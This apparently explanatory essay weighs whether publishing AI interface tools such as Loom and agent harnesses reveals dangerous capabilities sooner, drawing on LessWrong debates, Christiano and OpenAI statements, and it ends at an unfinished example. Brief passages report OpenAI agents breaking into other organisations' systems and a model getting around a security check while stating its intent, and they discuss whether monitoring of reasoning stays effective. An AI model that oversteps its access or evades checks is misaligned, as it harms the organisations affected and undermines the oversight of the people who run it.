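# Does open-sourcing powerful AI interface tools reveal dangerous capabilities sooner?

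## What the question asks

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most people use one through a chat window, but other software can make the same model useful for work that is slow or impossible in a chat window. An interface tool is any software between a model and its user or surroundings that changes what people can do with the model without retraining it.

In 2024 the developer of one such tool asked on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, whether to publish it. The post, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, is by the user AtillaYasar, whose comments page, *All of AtillaYasar's Comments + Replies*, includes the post author's replies to a critic. "Cyborg" means a person who works closely with a model through software and stays in charge of it.

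AtillaYasar's program does much more than send a prompt and display the response. The user puts text into blocks on the screen and writes code that assembles them into a message for the model. Other code processes the reply as it arrives and again when it is complete. For example, the user can ask for a list of titles and passages in a fixed data format, and the program loads them as titled blocks, which are easier to browse than one long answer.

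Open-sourcing the tool would let anyone run and change its code, but AtillaYasar would first have had to test it, document it and probably rewrite much of it. The draft gives one goal for the decision, which is to lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. AtillaYasar leaned towards publishing because better open tools would show people sooner what existing models can do. If that reasoning is right, the tool should be released as soon as possible; otherwise, the author can skip the work.

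### Loom and a coding agent

Loom is a writing tool from the early days of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes its design. GPT-3 takes a text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to many continuations. An ordinary writing assistant shows one of them, while Loom keeps several and displays them as a tree. The user can pick a branch, edit it, ask for more continuations from that point, or go back to an earlier fork.

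At some points in a sentence, the model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and forking the tree there would only produce nonsense. At others, it spreads the probability over several tokens that each lead somewhere sensible. Reynolds and McDonell therefore describe a method that takes different tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, so the tree stays narrow where the text is predictable and widens where it could go several ways.

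Loom is a tool in which a person chooses each step. Five people used it with GPT-3 to write the equivalent of thousands of pages. They found long-range coherence surprisingly easy to keep, even though GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, because they selected the branches that fitted. Three of them reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. This is the builders' own account of a very small trial with no comparison group, so it explains how such a tool helps but not how much.

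A harness, also called a scaffold, lets a model act over many steps by itself, with memory, commands and other programs. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, contains one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out what happens after a user types a request:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains instructions, a list of the tools available (one of them runs commands on the user's computer), a note on permissions and the current folder, and the request itself.
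2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, whose output is either a message for the user or a call for one of the tools.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each result makes the prompt longer, so the harness also has to keep the prompt within the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The user may have typed one sentence, and the main output is often a set of changed files on their machine.

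AtillaYasar was thinking of reading and writing tools like Loom, and noted that good coding tools already existed. The question also applies to harnesses, but the answer may differ, because someone using Loom to do harm has to recognise a useful continuation at every fork, while a harness lets them delegate much of that work.

### Publishing a tool and publishing a model

Neither of these tools contains a model. The instructions in Loom's public code repository, socketteer's *loom*, cover both entering a key for a commercial service such as OpenAI's and running a version of Meta's Llama 3 model on one's own computer. Codex's code is also public, and Bolin explains that users can connect it to any service that follows the same technical interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the program as independent of any particular model.

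Publishing a tool is a separate decision from releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. If AtillaYasar publishes a program that calls a closed model, nobody gains a copy of that model, and the company that runs it can still refuse a request or close an account. No company has that control when the same program runs an open-weight model on a user's own machine. The effect of releasing a tool therefore depends on which models people can connect to it. A tool written for the models of 2024 may work, with small changes, on much stronger ones two years later, and its author cannot recall the copies people already have.

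### Capability overhang and discourse lag

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models could do with the best tools and what they do with the tools in common use. This gap can be large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The term has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) likewise describes it as innovation running ahead of adoption. If the best possible tool were already famous and free but hardly anyone used it, OpenAI's overhang would be wide, but AtillaYasar's would be zero and publishing more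 tools would not change it.

Discourse lag is the extent to which public and expert discussion trails what existing models can do. AtillaYasar's reasoning is that people judge a model by the interfaces they know, so poor interfaces lead them to underrate it. The draft puts this as a formula:

discourse lag = model capability × (amplification of the best possible interface − amplification of the current interface)

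Amplification is the factor by which an interface multiplies what a person can get from the model. In an invented example, a model has a capability of 10 units, the best possible interface triples it, and the current interface multiplies it by 1.5. The lag is 10 × (3 − 1.5), or 15 units. If a new model has a capability of 20 and the interfaces stay the same, the lag doubles to 30, even though no one has hidden anything.

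Those 15 units measure capability, although "lag" suggests a length of time. Converting them to time requires a rate. If the well-known interfaces improve enough to close 5 units a year, people will see what the model can do in three years. At 30 units a year, they will see it in six months. A release would change this rate, which determines how long policymakers and defenders have, but the formula has no term for it.

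The formula has other weak points. Nobody can observe the best possible interface, only the best one so far, so any measured lag is a minimum. A single multiplier is also crude. AtillaYasar seems to accept this, writing in separate notes that GPT-4 can probably do some things that GPT-2 cannot, however good the interface. Most importantly, the right-hand side is the overhang, which equals the lag only if discussion keeps exact pace with the tools in common use. Discussion may fall behind those tools, or get ahead of them if researchers show what a private tool can do without releasing its code.

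### Four dates

To compare publishing with not publishing we have to follow a capability through time. Four dates are enough for a simple version:

- E, when the capability exists, in the sense that some available model could do the thing with a good enough tool
- K, when it is widely known
- M, when it is widely usable for harm
- D, when defences against it are in place.

Discourse lag, measured in time, is K − E. Warning time, M − K, is the time between a dangerous capability becoming widely known and becoming widely usable for harm. Exposure, D − M, is how long the capability is widely usable for harm before defences are in place, or zero if the defences come first.

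K is the hardest of these to define, because "widely known" depends on the audience. Researchers who test models may know of a capability long before the public does. Defenders, such as the engineers who secure a hospital's network, must know of it before they can start work, and officials must know before they can write a rule or fund a programme. Public knowledge matters mostly because it puts pressure on officials. Attackers are a separate case, because when they learn of a capability, it brings M closer and protects no one. Ordinary customers also differ widely. Fortune (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as saying that the company's frontier users use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user. This is the company's own measure and a rather loose one, but it suggests how differently two people may picture the same product. In the example below, K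 is the date for the defenders and officials whose work leads to D.

**Example – One capability, three histories**

All the figures are invented. A model released in month 0 could do something dangerous if given a good tool. One programmer has such a tool. Defences take six months to build, counting from K.

In the first history, the programmer keeps the tool private. Others eventually build something similar, and the capability becomes widely known in month 12 and widely usable for harm in month 14. In the second, the programmer publishes the tool immediately. Defenders and officials know about the capability by month 3, and misuse is practical by month 4. In the third, the programmer again keeps the tool private, but attackers discover the capability independently and can use it widely from month 10, three months before defenders understand what is happening.

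| History | E | K | M | D | Lag (K − E) | Warning time (M − K) | Exposure (D − M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool | 0 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Published tool | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Private tool, attackers first | 0 | 13 | 10 | 19 | 13 | −3 | 9 |

Compared with the first history, publication cuts the lag by nine months, as AtillaYasar hoped, but exposure grows from four months to five. Defences arrive six months after K, so exposure equals six months minus the warning time. Publication brings knowledge forward by nine months and misuse by ten, so the warning time shrinks from two months to one.

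Compared with the third history, publishing the tool cuts exposure from nine months to five. It brings knowledge forward by ten months but misuse by only six, because the attackers would have managed without help fairly soon. If defences take equally long in both cases and misuse comes before they are ready, a release shortens exposure only if it brings K forward by more than M, which the size of the lag does not determine.

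Exposure also depends on the six months that defences take. If they took twelve months in every history, all three exposures would be six months longer and the order would stay the same. But a published tool may help defenders work faster, for instance by letting them test their own systems. If they then needed four months instead of six, they would finish in month 7, and exposure would be three months, less than in the first history. A release may not speed them up if the slow part is replacing old equipment or passing a law.

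Months of exposure don't measure damage, since a month in which thousands of people misuse a capability is worse than one in which a few do. The four dates also follow only one capability at a time. Tamsin Leake, the critic who answered AtillaYasar below the draft, had a different worry, that good tools and the excitement around them help people build stronger and less controllable AI. In terms of the four dates, a release could bring forward E for the next capability, so a defender who gained a month on the first capability might face the next one six months early.

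## The case for open release

### The draft's argument

The argument in *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* begins with software design and ends with human survival. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Good interfaces unlock a great deal of ability that existing models already have.
2. People judge AI by the interfaces they know, and so underrate it.
3. Someone will find the hidden ability eventually, even if one programmer keeps quiet.
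4. People who know earlier what models can do are in a better position to make policy, fund safety work and cooperate.
5. Building good tools in the open therefore lowers the risk that AI destroys humanity.

AtillaYasar asserts the first premise in the draft ("by a huge amount") but leaves its defence for another time. Other notes contain some of that defence. In them, AtillaYasar claims in extravagant terms that GPT-3 could probably have taken over the world in 2020 if anyone had known how to channel and recombine its output. AtillaYasar also gives a more practical reason, which is that agents that run by themselves are brittle and a system the user can pause is more robust.

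However, AtillaYasar's follow-up post, *AI alignment via civilizational cognitive updates*, says that pasting text into a chat window and asking for a summary or other treatment seems to give over 95% of the benefits of AI, despite all the work that went into the better tool. Suppose that tool triples a model's capability, like the best interface in the earlier invented example. A chat window would then multiply it by at least 2.85, and a model with a capability of 10 would have a lag of at most 1.5 units instead of 15. This is one user's impression, and the same post says that the ceiling for such tools is very high. Still, the remark suggests that publishing this program would reveal little, even if a much better one would reveal a lot.

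The third premise is that a capability overhang cannot last. The draft compares it to a dam waiting to burst and allows only one exception, which is if nobody but AtillaYasar ever designs such tools. In the comments, AtillaYasar added that even a weak superintelligence, an AI somewhat more capable than people, would build the tools for its users. Humanity would then face a level of power it had not known about and had no chance to prepare for.

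The benefits and risks of releasing a tool depend largely on how soon others would build it. If someone else would publish an equivalent next month, releasing it now brings both public knowledge and misuse forward by about a month at most. If nobody else would do so for five years, the release could give policymakers far more time to respond, but it would also give attackers the tool years early. The premise that others would build the tool anyway therefore makes a release look harmless mainly in cases where it would also achieve little.

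The fourth premise is about persuasion. Influencing policy, raising money, building institutions and telling developers that their technology is dangerous all involve talking to people, and AtillaYasar expects those who underrate the models to be harder to convince. The follow-up post summarizes this as "Can't solve a problem you can't see." It gives two examples of events that changed the discussion, neither of which required publishing a tool: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifying before Congress, and Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, speaking openly on a podcast about a 25% chance of doom.

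AtillaYasar accepts that impressive tools add to the excitement about AI and speed up its development. The counterargument is that faster development is bad partly because it leaves less time for discussion and for building institutions, and reducing the discourse lag gives some of that time back. As a hypothetical example, if a release brings a dangerous future model forward by six months and public understanding forward by nine, institutions gain three months, but they would lose three months if the figures were swapped.

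### Misuse and who benefits

Because the draft's only goal is to prevent extinction, AtillaYasar says it is not really a problem if someone uses the tool to hack somebody or to discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Such incidents might even do good on balance by alerting people to dangers they had not known about.

People do learn from incidents, but if the first public sign of a capability is an attack, misuse has started before the capability is widely known. Small attacks may still alert defenders before large ones, or prepare them for the next capability, provided that somebody notices the attack and works out how the attacker did it. Those attacks still harm people, and the draft deliberately leaves the victims out of its calculation. Someone who cares about ordinary crime as well as extinction would have to include them.

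AtillaYasar also expects a good balance because a tool for handling text should help alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, more than people building stronger models. Much of alignment is reading, writing and argument, while building stronger models is mostly coding and running experiments on large numbers of chips. In the comments, AtillaYasar conceded that the tool would help both groups and said the benefit should "overwhelmingly" favour alignment before anyone publishes the code, but the draft does not show that the tool meets this demanding standard.

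### Claude's objections

AtillaYasar showed an earlier version of the draft to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published parts of its replies after failing to find a good counterargument. The first reply reduced the case to a chain in which a better interface demonstrates what models can do, researchers change their beliefs, and more of them work on alignment. Researchers might instead respond by wanting to build something more powerful, so the demonstration might speed up work on capabilities as well as alignment. Changing their beliefs also might not be enough, since many researchers who fully accept that AI could cause extinction still work on making it more capable.

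Another reply was that people's desire to avoid human extinction, though it seems obvious, is a poor guide to how they will behave. Most people believe in climate change but don't change their lives much, people smoke knowing it can kill them, and engineers kept working on nuclear weapons after the Manhattan Project. The suggested explanations were that people discount large future risks, assume someone else will deal with them, and pursue their careers, status and whatever problem interests them.

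These objections weaken the hope of changing individual researchers more than the hope of changing policy. A law can work without every engineer giving up a career over a distant risk. Smoking became much less common in many countries after governments taxed tobacco and banned smoking in public places. But that took decades, and AtillaYasar believed that AI could kill everyone in less than five years. The draft's argument works only if knowledge produces institutions quickly, and the draft doesn't show that this happens.

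### Christiano on sharing information about agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a more careful case in 2023. He had helped start ARC Evals, a team that tested whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude could be dangerous. He wrote at the team's request, but the views were his own. The team had just described some of its work without giving transcripts or details of the agents it had tested, and Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

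He was discussing language model agents, which are models working inside a harness. The information he wanted to share included test tasks, results and descriptions of what particular agents did well or badly. It also included design details that might slightly improve on the best available agents, where those details were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano also argued that early work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for a sudden burst of investment when models were more dangerous. Companies were spending billions of dollars on making models larger. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal for performance, he saw a risk he called "dry tinder", in which a small amount of extra money could later produce a large jump.

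Christiano also argued that understanding what models can do has a large effect on safety. Developers who underestimate a model will not protect it well enough against theft. They may also trust a test because they wrongly assume the model cannot tell it from real use. Unless there is a dramatic accident, information about dangerous capabilities will be one of the main things that prompts governments to act. He thought this understanding mattered most over the following few years, when the greatest danger was that AI would take people by surprise. In the longer run, the capabilities would probably become clear anyway.

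People who build models already have a good sense of what those models can do, so a clear public account teaches them less than it teaches officials, journalists and scientists in other fields. The builders were also already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would speed them up only a little, and shortages of chips, trained staff and money would hold them back. Christiano thought policy was more sensitive to clarity and consensus.

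Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, for example, that ratio would mean acceleration raised it by 2% to 4%. He called the ratio a wild guess and had no data behind it. It is useful mainly for showing how wrong he would have to be before his conclusion changed.

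### A day now and a day later

Christiano's argument about dry tinder also has numbers in it, and these can be checked more closely. Suppose that better agents bring powerful AI one day closer now, but that progress later is slower because people have already made the easy improvements. Let c be the number of days regained later, and let each of those days be worth v days now. The net gain, measured in present days, is

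cv − 1

His best guess for c was 0.5. He put v at about 2 because he expected that by then far more people would be working on safety, with failures they could study in the laboratory and systems closer to the ones that worry them. The net gain is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm on balance. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, which with v = 2 give a net gain between −1 and +0.8.

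He also thought that a later day would often be worth much more than two present days. For policy, he expected the value of a day to double several more times. The table adds a column for v = 4.

| Days regained later (c) | Net gain if v = 2 | Net gain if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Suppose acceleration loses one day now and regains c days later, and each later day is worth v times as much as the day lost. Acceleration is then worthwhile if c is greater than 1/v. If v = 4, for example, it has to regain more than a quarter of a day. If it regains nothing, the loss is a full day whatever the value of v.

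Speeding up every kind of progress by a day brings powerful AI a day closer, so Christiano took the average value of c across all kinds of progress to be zero. He expected c to be above average in areas that receive little investment, because these can expand easily later, and well below zero for computer chips. The estimate therefore depends on agents being neglected, which was plausible in 2023. By 2026, the large AI companies were selling coding agents as major products and putting a lot of work into their harnesses. There is probably less easy progress left in that area, so one more open harness would regain less time. Reading and writing tools like Loom or AtillaYasar's program have had less commercial attention, so c may be higher for them.

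One commenter objected that people who work on agents now also learn how to build them, so they will get more out of stronger models later. This would lower c, perhaps below zero. Another pointed out that the calculation relies on regaining days after the next large advance, which may not happen if that advance is catastrophic.

### The limit of Christiano's support

These arguments don't justify publishing a powerful tool. Christiano tentatively guessed that improving agents was good on balance, but he said he would be hesitant to accelerate them deliberately to improve safety. He strongly discouraged anyone from making this a project, partly because companies would look for the same improvements anyway. His ratio of 5 to 10 applies to information about capabilities. A released harness provides some of that information, but it also gives every user a working program, which accelerates agents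 much more than a table of test results does.

Publishing the results without the program might inform the public almost as early as a full release would, while speeding up misuse much less. AtillaYasar came close to this position after the follow-up post. A critic of the post objected that some information makes the world worse, and AtillaYasar agreed that it read like an argument for more information in every case. In a later reply, AtillaYasar gave an example of sharing done well, which was telling people that OpenAI is building something it neither understands nor controls, without telling them how.

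Still, a program can persuade people in a way that a report cannot, because anyone can run it and see the result without having to trust the researchers. Christiano's argument is compatible with this advantage, but he does not estimate its size. An advocate of releasing tools would have to show that the advantage outweighs the extra help to developers and to people who would misuse the tools.

### Would agents stay easy to follow?

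Christiano was relaxed about better agents partly because he thought a harness made a model's work easier to oversee, since it divided a task into steps that people could read. He also thought an agent built this way could reach a given level of ability with a smaller model, which would be less likely to have learned to deceive its developers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents end to end, setting them long tasks in complicated environments and rewarding the final result instead of designing the steps by hand. The models would then plan more internally, and what they wrote down would reflect that planning less faithfully. He considered this among the worst ways to build AI that people can audit and control. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so the dispute was more about the merits of agents than of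 disclosure.

Christiano replied that models did much better when they could write out their reasoning, and that they seemed to have learned to do this almost entirely by copying how people reason in text. He expected the advantage of written reasoning and tool use over immediate answers to keep growing. He guessed that training on results would add little and would still produce agents that worked in steps a person could at least superficially follow. He also revised his post to clarify that he meant improvements to the harness. He added that anyone who liked sharing information for its own sake could accept his conclusion without agreeing with him about agents.

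Training has since moved partly in the direction Habryka expected. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason at length before answering, and developers have since used similar methods to train models for long tasks with tools. AtillaYasar cites o1 as an example of developers building into a model's weights a trick that users had found by experimenting about four years earlier. Developers can train techniques that start in a harness into the model itself, which weakens the idea that work on harnesses reduces reliance on opaque models.

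The steps have remained readable to a useful extent, as Christiano expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around a security check and stated in its written reasoning that it meant to. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that monitoring such reasoning may become less effective as models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. So Habryka seems to have been closer to right about how developers would train agents, while the evidence is mixed on how much of the agents' reasoning developers can still read.

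### Iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing its own products in steps and using what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. It calls this iterative deployment and explains it most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025.

The post contrasts two ways AI could develop. In one, AI changes suddenly from a toy into something that transforms the world, and developers can prepare only by treating current systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took this approach when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In the other, which the company now accepts, AI improves through a series of increasingly useful systems. Releasing each one shows how people misuse it and gives society time to adapt before the next.

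This is close to Christiano's worry about dry tinder. In the invented example, an interface that suddenly raised amplification from 1.5 to 3 would double overnight what users could get from a model. Five releases over two years, each adding 0.3, would reach the same level but give people time to react after each. Anyone with a private tool who finds this argument convincing should publish small improvements early, and should worry about a programmer who works in secret for two years and then publishes everything at once.

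OpenAI does not think the argument justifies releasing everything. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the model had developed instead of the model itself. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI statement, likewise said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. But according to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

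OpenAI still defended iterative deployment after serious failures in 2026. In July, it said that limited internal use of a new model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests missed, and that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Altman repeated the argument in November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Chinese report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality.

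The July case supports monitored use much more than it supports open release. OpenAI found the problems while only its own staff had access, and it could watch the model, pause it, write new tests and then restore access. A programmer who puts a harness online has none of these controls and may never hear what users did with it. The hope that people will adapt if they meet new abilities gradually still applies to open tools.

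Altman also defends broad access on other grounds. He told POLITICO, in an interview summarised in Ukrainian in УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, that he would not restrict access in return for a guarantee against large-scale hacking, fraud and other abuse. He expects the benefits to be many times greater than the harm, and he finds it unacceptable for a single laboratory to decide who may use the strongest models. Like AtillaYasar, he would tolerate some misuse but not a catastrophe. But his argument is about benefits and power, so it would hold even if openness gave nobody any earlier warning.

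OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), says that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, and that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. This would require more proof in advance than learning from each release does.

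OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for the thresholds, used alongside other evaluations. But a better harness does not change a model's perplexity. GPT-6 Astra had the same perplexity with the two harnesses that gave it such different scores on the puzzle games. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss the kind of overhang that worried AtillaYasar, and the other evaluations would catch it only if the testers used tools as good as the best available.

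## The case for keeping tools private

AtillaYasar's argument depends on the assumption that people who learn what AI can do will mostly become more careful. In a reply below the draft, Tamsin Leake expected the opposite. Leake co-founded Orthogonal and heads its research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

### One capable builder

When people, companies and states see how powerful AI is, some will decide to build it and others will become afraid of it. Leake thought, while stressing that this was uncertain, that the builders would do more damage than the frightened would prevent, because one strong enough builder could kill everyone and the frightened would struggle to stop them all.

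A hypothetical example shows how much extra caution it would take to offset new builders. Suppose 20 groups are building advanced AI and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A release that inspires five more groups to join raises it to 22%. If the release also leads to rules that halve each group's risk, the total falls to 12%. If the rules cut each group's risk by only a tenth, the total is 20%, still higher than before the release. Public alarm lowers the risk only if it changes what the builders do, and to cancel out the five newcomers, the resulting rules would have to make every group about a fifth safer.

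Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quotes. He worried that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could easily build an unsafe AI. He assumed that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and that there would be a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. He still thought sharing was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped OpenAI recruit.

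Sutskever's point about hardware weakens the argument against releasing a program like AtillaYasar's, because the program doesn't supply chips and the companies that own enough of them already know that AI is powerful. The argument works better against publicity that persuades a rich newcomer, such as a government, to start building. Leake objected most to OpenAI turning its GPT models into products and creating a public frenzy, and less to the company building them. ChatGPT had been public for about two years by the time of AtillaYasar's draft, so one more writing tool would have added little to that frenzy.

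### AtillaYasar's objections

Leake also argued that if nobody tells the public that AI is powerful, a larger share of the people who realise it will have done so by thinking hard, and that such people are more likely to ask whether they should build it at all. Leake wanted alignment researchers to have easier access to AI tools and insights than everyone else.

AtillaYasar took this to mean that only reasonable people would understand how powerful the tools are. Leake denied this and said the claim was about proportions. But a favorable proportion is not enough if a single capable and careless builder can kill everyone. Secrecy then has to reduce the number of such builders who know how powerful the tools are, and it is least likely to keep that knowledge from people inside AI companies.

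The filter may also select for the wrong qualities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 438* (2025) that seeing recent progress in AI takes curiosity, affordable access to strong models, time to experiment, and the ability to turn curiosity into tasks for a model. None of these makes a person cautious. Clark's list also complicates AtillaYasar's argument, because better interfaces would solve only part of the problem. A person with no spare time won't learn much from a free program that takes an afternoon to set up.

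AtillaYasar's second objection was that a cyborg tool leaves the model unchanged and is not itself a powerful unaligned AI. AtillaYasar also asked why people who saw a good tool wouldn't build more tools like it, instead of more of the opaque models that big companies make. Leake replied that the argument applied to anything that helps people build dangerous AI, including insights and ordinary chat assistants. In another discussion, Leake wrote that even a controllable AI tool can help someone build an uncontrollable AI, and that a harmless "superassistant" would need only one query to produce world-ending code.

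This reply makes the argument much broader. If ordinary assistants are harmful for the same reason, the case against releasing any particular tool depends on how much it adds to what everyone can already use. A slightly better way to browse text adds much less than a harness that can run experiments overnight.

AtillaYasar also objected that dangerous capabilities would emerge anyway, perhaps with the power in the wrong hands. Leake agreed that they would emerge, but thought the world would be in far more danger by then. Somebody therefore had to save it beforehand, Leake argued, and every delay would give them more time.

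Orthogonal and AtillaYasar disagreed about what the time gained by secrecy is for. Orthogonal was trying to define mathematically a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligent AI. A small group can do that without informing the public, so secrecy hardly hinders it. AtillaYasar was hoping for laws, institutions and cooperation, which need informed people outside the field. A year of delay could be very valuable to Orthogonal but do little to help legislators who are told nothing during it.

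Leake didn't rely on research alone, and in a comment on Leake's profile page recommended donating to organisations that try to slow AI down, such as PauseAI. PauseAI campaigns in public and has to persuade people that AI is dangerous. Campaigners can do this without releasing any tools, but it is in tension with the hope that the public will think about AI less.

AtillaYasar reported learning two things from the exchange. The first was that good tools let people experiment, and their findings can lead unpredictably to big advances in AI research. The second was that closing a capability overhang can be seen as a bad event that people might prevent. In *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, AtillaYasar had treated it as inevitable and asked only how soon it would happen.

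The remaining crux was whether the tools would help people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. AtillaYasar planned to look into this and write a post about it, but admitted in a later comment that the question had been too difficult to think about. Feeling obliged to answer Leake had been getting in the way of other work, so AtillaYasar moved on without settling the question.

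### When the idea does the harm

Leake applied the same argument to software, insights and the news that AI is powerful, but these spread in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* helps distinguish them. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific details that are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the danger, because a capable person can work out the details. Proof that something is possible can have the same effect, since others then know that the effort won't be wasted. In an attention hazard, the information is already available, and the harm comes from pointing people to it.

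A well-known example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that journalists later found on one of the group's computers, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The warnings were true and made for good reasons, but they also drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons.

For an interface tool, the data is the code, and the idea might be that a model writes much better when a person can see many continuations and choose among them. A popular video of the tool could send thousands of people to an old paper that hardly anyone had read. If AtillaYasar published the video but kept the code private, that would remove only the data hazard. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the program is to rebuild. A competent programmer could make a simple version of Loom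 from its published description, but a harness that a company refined for two years would be much harder to copy from a video.

Publishing results without the program, as Christiano's argument suggests, therefore still has a downside. It may be worth accepting, because attention also reaches officials and defenders. But a sentence that warns some readers can inspire others, so a writer who wants only to warn has to choose the audience as well as the words. Leake calls information that becomes dangerous when it gets out an "exfohazard", and unlisted some posts because others were being careless with such information.

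### Barriers around a useful tool

NicholasKees and janus, two LessWrong users, faced AtillaYasar's problem a year earlier. In their 2023 post, which heads LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page, they proposed building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers to use them. They wanted to get useful work out of language models without turning them into agents, so in their plan the person does all the steering. People at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, helped develop the idea, and the company hosted its own version of Loom.

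They saw dual use as the weakest part of their plan, meaning that a tool built for one purpose also serves another. A program that helps alignment researchers think might help people building stronger models just as much. They agreed with AtillaYasar's later point that the two kinds of research look different when examined closely, but they didn't think this made the tools safe to share.

They also worried that a person would not stay in charge of a tool like Loom for long. Each time a Loom user picks a branch, the choice is a small record of human judgement. Developers would always be tempted to collect these records and automate the choosing, because that saves time and lets the work scale up. This would turn a writing tool into part of an agent, and an open release would let anyone try it.

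The first and mildest barrier NicholasKees and janus suggested for keeping the tools within the alignment community was to avoid public demonstrations. This limits the spread of ideas and attention, since people are unlikely to copy something they have never seen, but it also hides the capability from officials and the public. It is the opposite of what AtillaYasar wanted, even if the code stays private.

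The next was to avoid systems that work as soon as someone installs them. A rough program full of unexplained settings deters casual users, but not a skilled engineer at an AI company. The preparation that AtillaYasar was reluctant to do would remove this barrier, so publishing the rough code would have been a halfway option that took less work and attracted fewer users of every kind.

If these soft barriers seemed too weak, the authors would stop publishing significant parts of the code and restrict who could use new tools. Closed code protects the details that are hard to rediscover. Restricted access lets the developer choose and remove users, but any user can describe the tool to a friend or take a job at an AI company. The authors said they must be willing to abandon a line of work or shut down the whole project if the risks seemed too great.

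Abandonment is the only one of these measures that also gives up the benefit to alignment research, and it is probably the hardest to carry out after years of work. The others let a developer release a program later if it turns out to be harmless, whereas a public release cannot be undone. This is a good reason to wait when the answer is likely to become clearer soon, but only a weak one if nobody is trying to find out.

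NicholasKees and janus also admitted that the soft barriers would probably work less well the more their methods sped up research. A program that saves researchers ten minutes a week may stay private because nobody else wants it. But if a program doubles researchers' output, colleagues will ask how they do it, the researchers will want to tell them, and companies will have a reason to hire them or copy the program. Soft barriers therefore work best for the tools that least need protection, so a developer who has built something excellent has to use strict barriers early, before its value is obvious.

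The community did not keep all such tools private. Loom's code is public, and the same LessWrong page lists a 2024 post by NicholasKees and Sofia Vanhanen about another interface, Pantheon. These examples show that people who took the risk seriously still judged some tools fit for public discussion, not that either release was a mistake.

### The most optimistic developer decides

NicholasKees and janus ended with a warning about the unilateralist's curse, a term coined by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, and the one with the most favourable estimate acts.

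**Example – Several programmers with the same tool**

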